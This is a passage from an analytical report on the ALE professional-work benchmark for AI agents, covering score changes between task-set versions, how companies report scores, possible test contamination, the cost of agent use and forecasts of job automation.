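The v1.1 leaderboard also has no difficulty tiers, so nobody outside the team can tell how Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6.2 Astra would do on the hardest tasks, or how many of those tasks are still in the set. Opus 5.5's six out of 38 on v1 is the best published result on the hardest tasks.

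One chart on the v1.1 page is unreliable. It is supposed to show the best result for each harness, but it gives 25% for Codex, 23% for ALE-Claw and 15.8% for Claude Code, while the main table on the same page gives 42.6%, 45.9% and 43.4%. The chart also includes Cursor, Droid and two other harnesses that have no v1.1 results. Most of its figures match the June results, so Snorkel AI seems to have carried it over from the old page.

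### How much of the increase came from the revision

Agents with results on both sets give the best evidence of whether the test became easier.

| Agent | Effort on v1 and v1.1 | v1 (152 tasks) | v1.1 (122 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Not given for either | 34.2% (52 tasks) | 42.6% (52 tasks) | +8.4 |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | Maximum for both | 28.3% (43) | 35.2% (43) | +6.9 |
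| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Maximum for both | 38.2% (58) | 43.4% (53) | +5.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Codex | High, then maximum | 27.0% (41) | 29.5% (36) | +2.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code | High, then maximum | 29.6% (45) | 29.5% (36) | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Extra high, then maximum | 30.6% (46.5) | 30.3% (37) | −0.3 |

GPT-6 Astra completed 52 tasks both before and after the team removed 30 from the test, and Kimi K3 completed 43 both times. If the team had removed tasks at random, GPT-6 Astra would have lost about ten of its successes and kept roughly the same percentage. The mean scores show a similar pattern, with each agent earning nearly the same total number of points on the smaller set. The simplest explanation is that the team dropped tasks on which these agents had scored close to zero. Repairs to graders that had rejected good work could have had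 a similar effect.

GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit this explanation. It lost nine or ten successes, about as many as removing tasks at random would, and its mean score fell from 53.6 to 48.4. Its effort setting was higher on v1.1, but that probably made little difference, since it output about 25,000 tokens per task on both sets. A technical fault or more refusals in the second run could have lowered its score. The two MiniMax results also barely changed.

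The effort labels are not fully reliable either. In October, LLM Reference, a site that tracks AI test scores, listed MiniMax's v1 run in Claude Code as maximum effort, but the archived leaderboard now lists the same score as high effort.

The revision probably added several points to the strongest agents' scores, but the exact amount is uncertain. Opus 5.5 is the most useful case because it had the top score on the v1 leaderboard and its settings were the same on both. It gained 5.2 points from the change of test set. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 5.5 on the revised test, a difference of three tasks. Together, these differences account for the 7.7-point rise in the best published score, from 38.2% to 45.9%.

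The same reasoning gives a rough correction to the headline increase of 23.5 points from June to December. Subtracting the 5.2 points that Opus 5.5 gained from the revision leaves about 18. Using GPT-5.5's later score of 26.6% as the starting point lowers the increase to about 16 points, which is still rapid progress for six months.

### Which measure the companies quote

AI companies use both of ALE's measures in their announcements, and readers can easily confuse them. In the September launch post, OpenAI gave ALE scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both match the mean scores on the archived leaderboard, but the post does not label them as means, so a reader could conclude that Astra had completed about three in five tasks when it had completed about one in three.

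OpenAI also reports the best score that a model achieved at any effort setting, which favours whichever run happened to go well. The October results for GPT-6.1 Terra show how much this can matter. According to LLM Reference, OpenAI published these mean scores for it on v1:

| Effort setting | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Low | 55.9 |
| Medium | 57.6 |
| High | 57.2 |
| Extra high | 58.5 |
| Maximum | 60.0 |

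The best of the five is about two points above their average. Medium effort also scored slightly higher than high effort, a sign that chance accounts for some of these differences.

In October, Google reported a full-pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, a Google DeepMind model card reported a mean score of 75.8 on v1.1. These are different measures, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Argon's mean score on v1.1 was 69.0, which makes the comparable gain about seven points. That comparison is also imperfect, because Google had switched from ALE-Claw to its own harness, Antigravity CLI.

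The task set may also have changed between the two announcements. Argon's 39.5% equals 60 tasks out of 152, and no whole number of tasks out of 122 gives that score, so Google probably ran the original set. If so, Argon did slightly better on v1 than Opus 5.5, although the archived leaderboard does not include Argon. Argon would also be another agent that hardly gained from the revision, since it scored 40.2% on v1.1.

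Moonshot and the Chinese company MiniMax quote full-pass rates, which makes their models look weaker next to OpenAI's. LLM Reference puts all the companies' figures in a single ranking, where GPT-6.1 Terra is second with a mean score of 60.0 on v1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is fourth with a full-pass rate of 43.2% on v1.1. On Snorkel AI's v1.1 leaderboard, Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Terra on both measures, with a full-pass rate of 43.4% against 41.8% and a mean score of 74.4 against 69.8.

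LLM Reference also reports an upward trend of 32.6 points on the test between 23 October and 18 November. That figure equals Google's mean score minus Moonshot's full-pass rate, so it doesn't measure a real change.

Companies have good reason to use the mean score, since it reflects small improvements that the full-pass rate does not. But when it is written as a percentage, readers can mistake it for the share of tasks fully passed. Reporting both numbers, along with the task set and harness, would avoid this confusion.

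### More computing or better models

Agents could score higher simply because their developers let them work for longer. The amount of text they produce, including their reasoning, is a rough measure of how long they work. The table gives the totals for one run of the v1 tasks.

| Agent | Output tokens | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.4 million | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3.8 million | 30.6% |
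| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 6.3 million | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 3.7 million | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 22.1 million | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 11.9 million | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 25.9 million | 38.2% |

OpenAI's models improved without producing more text, so extra effort probably doesn't explain their gains. It may explain part of the gains for Anthropic's models, since Opus 5.5 produced seven times as much text as Opus 4.7 and more than twice as much as Opus 5. But Opus 5 completed more tasks than Opus 4.8 with about half the output, which suggests the model itself was better.

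GPT-6.1 Terra's scores also suggest that extra effort has a limited effect, since going from low to maximum raised its mean score by only about four points. Turning reasoning off seems to matter much more. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 5.7% of the v1.1 tasks with its effort set to "off", compared with 30.3% of the v1 tasks, for which the leaderboard gives no effort setting.

The cost of a given score has fallen faster than the top score has risen. The June leader, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 24.0% of the v1 tasks for $570 in model fees, or about $16 per completed task. GPT-6 Luna completed 25.0% for $21, or about 55 cents per completed task, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed 29.6% for $91. Opus 5.5, at the top of the leaderboard, cost $1,340, or about $23 per completed task.

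### Did the developers train on the test?

Training a model on a wide range of accounting, engineering and design work makes it better at those jobs, so a higher ALE score is then a fair result. The score would be misleading if the developer trained the model on close copies of the public tasks or on their answers.

OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional environments" as part of GPT-6 Astra's development. That could be the useful sort of training, and nothing in the launch post suggests that OpenAI used ALE's tasks for it. But developers have an incentive to prepare for the test, since several now advertise their scores on it.

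They also have the means, because anyone can access the public tasks' instructions and input files. The answers are restricted, and the team logs the name and email address of everyone who gets access to them, according to Berkeley RDI's *Reference (Ground-Truth) Data*. The log would help trace a leak but could not prevent one.

Contamination is an unlikely cause of the first increase. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 about five weeks after the ALE paper came out, which left little time to build training data from the public tasks. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and the models that followed them had several more months. If tuning to those tasks had become important, gains on v1 might have sped up in the autumn, but the record rose by 6.6 points in July and then by only 3.6 and 4.0.

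Results on other tests also suggest that most of the progress is real. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores on an index that combines several benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The order is the same on ALE v1.1, except that the first two swap places. A model tuned heavily to ALE would probably do better against its rivals on ALE than on the index, and none of these five clearly does.

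High ALE scores do not carry over to every test of professional work. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial-modeling tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the highest pass rate in Snorkel AI's November summary, at 15.8%. Gemini 4 Argon led WorkplaceAgents, another test on the same site, with 21.2%. Those tests may be harder or more strictly graded, so the lower scores are not evidence of tuning. They do suggest that an agent that completes two-fifths of ALE's public tasks can still fail most tasks in another test.

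Results from the private pool would be much better evidence, but the team has published none for any model released since June. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code is still the only agent with a published comparison between the two pools.

That old run makes a good, inexpensive test possible. On v1, Opus 5.5 beat Opus 4.7 by about 24 points in the same harness. The team could run Opus 5.5 on a random sample of 150 private tasks and compare its results with Opus 4.7's existing results on those tasks. At Opus 5.5's average cost on v1, the model fees would be about $1,300. The private pool has no Last-Exam tasks, so the gain there should be compared with the gain on the other public tasks. If the two gains were about equal, tuning to the public set could not explain much of the rise.

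## What the results say about forecasts of automated professional work

Commentators have used ALE's scores to argue that professionals' jobs are safe for now. The ALE paper argues that an agent that could pass the test would be ready for professional work. Both arguments depend on assumptions that the scores alone can't support.

### Who made the forecast

Sun and colleagues wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Sun did not name a forecaster in the remarks that PYMNTS quoted. The closest match comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

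That forecast is about ability and does not mention jobs. Amodei's forecasts about jobs came later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes one from a January 2026 essay, and Fortune (2026) reports others from the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), by economists and computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecasts slower progress and covers only text-based tasks.

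| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei: AI may be more capable than everyone | January 2026 | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Amodei: AI replaces the work of software engineers | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Amodei: AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2026 | 2027 to 2031 |
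| Mertens and colleagues: models do 88% to 97% of text-based tasks acceptably | July 2026 | 2030 |

In his essay, Amodei forecasts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but Fortune summarized the Davos remarks as saying that AI will eliminate half of all white-collar jobs within five years. The second claim is far stronger, because disruption can mean that a job changes, and most white-collar jobs are not entry-level. In the essay, Amodei also expects AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its exponential pace, which he says is not certain.

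Other forecasters are more cautious about dates. Mertens and colleagues call their 2030 figures an upper bound because they assume progress will not slow down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast agents are improving. In METR (2026), one of the researchers behind it points out that long-range forecasts are fragile. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

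Evidence for scepticism can also become outdated quickly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) contrasted Amodei's forecast with the finding that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. By July, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had a failure rate of 84%.

### "Agents fail most of the tasks, so professionals are safe for now"

Written out in full, this argument has four premises:

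1. Agents fail most of ALE's tasks.
2. A failed task gives an employer nothing of value.
3. Employers would use agents as ALE does, with one attempt and no human help.
4. Agents will not improve much in the period that "for now" covers.

The claim that agents fail most of the tasks was clearly true in June 2026, when the best agent failed 76% of them. In early December the best agent failed 52.5% of the revised set, so the claim was barely true.

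The assumption that agents will not improve is the weakest part of the argument. A forecast is about later agents than the ones tested. The June score was out of date within five weeks, so it would have been a poor basis for planning 2027 staffing.

Failed work can still be useful. Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 models from people with experience of the job in question. On their nine-point scale, 1 to 3 means that someone would have to redo most or all of the work, 4 to 6 that it is useful after editing, and 7 or more that a manager would accept it as delivered. ALE's full-pass rate counts both of the first two groups as failures.

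On that scale, 60% of the results were acceptable without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's. These rates are much higher than ALE's because the study's tasks involve only text, most take a person between one and ten hours, and the raters judged whether a hypothetical manager would accept the result. A manager might accept a report with a wrong figure that ALE's grading code would catch. The study therefore probably overstates how much of the work was correct, while ALE's full-pass rate understates how much of the work on its tasks was useful.

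An employer could also use an agent with a poor average success rate if it learned which tasks the agent does reliably and assigned it only those. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

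Agents that can't do a whole job may still replace workers by reducing the number a firm needs. If agents save a team of ten a third of its time, the firm could take on more work or cut the team to seven, and ALE's results don't help predict which it would choose.

### When delegation pays

A simple sum shows how a low pass rate can still save money. The prices are invented for illustration. Suppose a task takes $480 of an expert's time, an agent's attempt costs $10, and checking the result takes $60 of someone's time. If the work is wrong, the expert does the whole task from the beginning. With a pass rate of p, the average cost is:

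cost = $10 + $60 + (1 − p) × $480

Delegation breaks even when this equals $480, at a pass rate of 70 ÷ 480, or about 15%.

| Pass rate | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6% (break-even) | $480 | 0% |
| 24.0% (best on ALE v1, June) | $435 | 9% |
| 45.9% (best on ALE v1.1, late November) | $330 | 31% |

An agent that fails three times in four could therefore be worth using. The agent's fee hardly matters, since even a free agent would lower the break-even pass rate only to 12.5%. The cost of checking matters much more, because if it rose to $120, the break-even pass rate would be 27% and the firm would lose money at a pass rate of 24%.

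METR's researcher warns that each human intervention may also take longer as agents improve, because an agent that needs half as many will probably fail in more complicated ways.

The calculation assumes that failed work is worthless. If the expert could repair half of the failures for half the usual price, a pass rate of 24% would save 28%, almost as much as a pass rate of 45.9% without repairs. Choosing the right tasks would also help. A firm would save about 20% overall if it somehow knew which 24 of every 100 tasks the agent would pass and delegated only those.

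The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If one faulty result in ten gets through instead, then at a pass rate of 45.9%, about five of every 100 delegated tasks reach the client with a mistake. The recorded cost falls from $330 to $304, and the apparent saving rises to 37%, because the expert redoes less work.

If each of those mistakes costs more than about $3,260 to fix, delegating costs the firm more than it saves. At a 24% pass rate, the break-even cost falls to about $1,075 because more of the agent's results are faulty. A wrong figure might cost much less than that in an internal memo and far more in published accounts. Experts also make mistakes, so a real calculation should count only the agent's additional ones.

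A single pass rate isn't enough to determine whether agents are useful. The same agent could save money on spreadsheets that are quick to check and lose money on engineering simulations that someone has to rerun. A METR researcher notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect.

### "An agent that passes is ready for the profession"

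Sun and colleagues make the opposite argument, from a high score that no agent has yet reached. They write that agents that had mastered such tests would be capable enough for "real industrial adoption". Their precedent is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Once researchers had a shared test of image recognition, progress sped up, and practical use often followed. The argument has four steps:

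1. ALE's tasks are real work from each profession.
2. Full credit means that the work meets a professional standard.
3. An agent that can do these tasks can do the profession's other work.
4. Industry can adopt agents that are able to do the work.

The first step is fairly sound because most tasks come from projects that experts had completed, though many of those experts are academics. The second step holds only where the grader is reliable, and *Veritas* found that some graders accept wrong answers.

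Generalizing from the tasks to the whole profession is a much larger step. The public set has only two or three tasks per subdomain. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would pass three tasks in a row about once in 16 tries, so a perfect result in one subdomain would prove little. The full collection averages 27 tasks per subdomain. An agent that passed all 27 would very probably have a success rate of at least 90% on similar tasks. It would have to pass about 150 varied tasks in a row to show a rate of at least 98% with the same confidence.

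Wang and colleagues sorted the activities in the federal occupation database into four groups: taking in information, thinking, producing output and dealing with other people. Human work draws on all four, and none dominates. ALE tests dealing with other people least, because it gives the agent nobody to talk to.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* requires a system that can use every tool available to a person working remotely, including a mouse and keyboard, and that can take directions from people and give them. An agent could get full marks on ALE without showing that it can give people directions.

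METR gives similar reasons why an agent that can do eight-hour tasks could not automate every job. Its test tasks come with everything a newcomer needs, whereas an employee uses knowledge of clients, colleagues and earlier decisions. Most jobs also have goals that no program can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks.

METR's November 2026 update includes some of the work that ALE's verifiability rule excludes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short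 on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

These two tasks are a small sample of work that needs judgement, and both come from research, but they are reason not to assume that success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of a job. When a program can grade the work, developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct results. Training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

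A low score on ALE is therefore better evidence about whether agents can automate a profession than a high one. Agents that can't do a large share of a profession's checkable tasks are not ready to do its work without supervision, but success on nearly all of those tasks would still leave the rest of the job untested.

Firms may also be slow to adopt capable agents, or change their hiring before agents can do a whole job. Sun and colleagues expect entry-level jobs held by graduates to be among the most affected.

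### Why two scores do not make a trend

The best full-pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 47.5% in early December. It is tempting to extend the line, but the answer depends on choices that two points can't settle:

- A straight line through the published scores reaches 100% in January 2028.
- Most of the increase remains after a correction for the revised task set and for the June leader's later score, about 16 points. A line with that slope reaches 100% in the summer of 2028.
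- If the share of failed tasks keeps shrinking at the same rate, from 76% to 52.5% every six months, agents reach 90% in early 2029 and never quite reach 100%.

METR has shown how much a change of tasks can affect a trend. In January 2026, it added 73 tasks to its collection, removed 15 and updated 53. The length of task that leading models could handle had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old collection, but every 131 days on the new one. The estimated task length for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

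METR could measure this effect because it had re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks. ALE has published results on both task sets for only six agents.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure covers a longer period than ALE's scores. It starts with the time that skilled people need for each task, then estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log T))

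Here T is the time a task takes a person, and a and b are numbers that METR fits to the agent's results. The time horizon is the value of T at which the chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, so an eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents usually finish much faster.

On METR's January 2026 task collection, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from a report by The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

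Even Cotra, a forecaster who follows the field closely, underestimated this pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from 14 January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The latest figure is close to the top of Cotra's range, though it comes from a collection with longer and more open-ended tasks.

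The horizons are uncertain. The error range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, tests how much the results depend on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

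The same proportional increase in the time a task takes a person can make it slightly harder or much harder for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as those that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily after that. Difficulty therefore increased much less between three and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

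Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they provide limited evidence about the professions in ALE. A METR researcher reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer screen than for software. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to 24 minutes to an hour of screen work. The gap has probably narrowed since, because the best agents have made large gains on ALE's desktop tasks.

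### What agents do with more time

*EdgeBench* (July 2026), a test from ByteDance's research group Seed, gives agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks. *EdgeBench* puts the average time agents work on an ALE task at roughly one hour, which doesn't show how long the task would take a person. Experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each EdgeBench task, but ALE has no measured human times for comparison.

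The agents can submit work during a run, receive feedback from a hidden grader and try again. ByteDance tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that their average scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score after time t = highest attainable score ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)^β)

Here m is the time at which the agent reaches half of its highest attainable score, and β sets how steep the curve is. If β were 1, an agent would reach 50% of its attainable score at time m, 67% at 2m and 80% at 4m. Each extra hour still raises the score, but by less than the hour before. Using scores from the first six and a half hours, the researchers could predict the average scores at 12 hours to within about a point.

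Agents' failures on ALE may not mean that professionals are safe from automation, because an ALE agent gets no feedback before its final grade. An employee can show a draft to a manager and correct it, and an agent that a firm used in the same way might do better than its ALE score suggests. Raising ALE's five-hour limit would probably help agents less than feedback would, since few of the June runs reached the limit.

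EdgeBench chose tasks that suit this way of working and left out those that depend mainly on seeing a screen. Only 19 of its 134 tasks are office work in fields such as finance, law, education and healthcare. Its results are therefore good evidence that time and feedback help on some long tasks, but weaker evidence about typical ALE tasks.

EdgeBench also found that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. METR's similar figure of 3.6 months measures something different, so neither confirms the other. Mertens and colleagues estimate that new models take 2.7 months to match the old success rate on tasks twice as long. In their data, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a doubling time of 2.7 months corresponds to a gain of just 8 to 10 points a year. Whether progress looks rapid or gradual depends partly on which of these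 figures a writer quotes.

### Evidence from workplaces

According to Newsroom America, a METR study published in November found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR released it with heavy redactions, so outsiders can check little of it. Most firms would probably gain less, because Anthropic's staff build the agents and much of their work is programming. Even a doubling of speed need not reduce staff, because a company racing its competitors may use the time to do more research.

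Few firms were using agents regularly in July, when PYMNTS's surveys found that only about 7% of US finance chiefs had agents in daily use. Agents may still be capable, since firms take time to test new systems and change how they work. A forecast about what agents can do could therefore come true well before a forecast about jobs.

### Which forecasts still stand

The evidence counts clearly against the claim that agents had already surpassed people in almost all jobs by the end of 2026. The best public agents still failed about half of a set of checkable tasks, most of which an expert had once completed. METR's results on judgement also count against the claim. But Amodei's original forecast allowed until the end of 2027, and ALE's results don't rule that out. For it to come true, agents would have to improve on open-ended work as well as on the tasks that ALE can grade.

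The deadline for Amodei's forecast about software engineers is January 2027. ALE is a poor test of the forecast because only 19 of the 122 revised tasks are in computing. METR's time horizons are more relevant, and based on them, the forecast will probably be wrong if taken literally. Even if an agent writes most of the code and completes half of all week-long tasks, an engineer still has to check which tasks it completed.

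The forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2031 remains unresolved. The delegation calculation shows that a firm could need fewer junior staff long before an agent's pass rate approaches 100%. Testing the forecast will require data on junior staff's hiring and pay, and a clear definition of disruption.

The 2030 forecast by Mertens and colleagues is also compatible with ALE's results. They count work as successful if a manager would accept it, and their tasks are text-based and mostly shorter than ALE's source projects. Models could reach 90% on that measure while agents still failed many of ALE's tasks.

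Forecasts of slow change have done worst when they relied on the June scores, which the best agents have since far exceeded. The researchers told The College Fix that roles built around decisions might stay secure longer than routine jobs, and this narrower expectation has held up better. METR's findings on judgement support it for now, but ALE can't test it because its tasks need answers that a grader can check.
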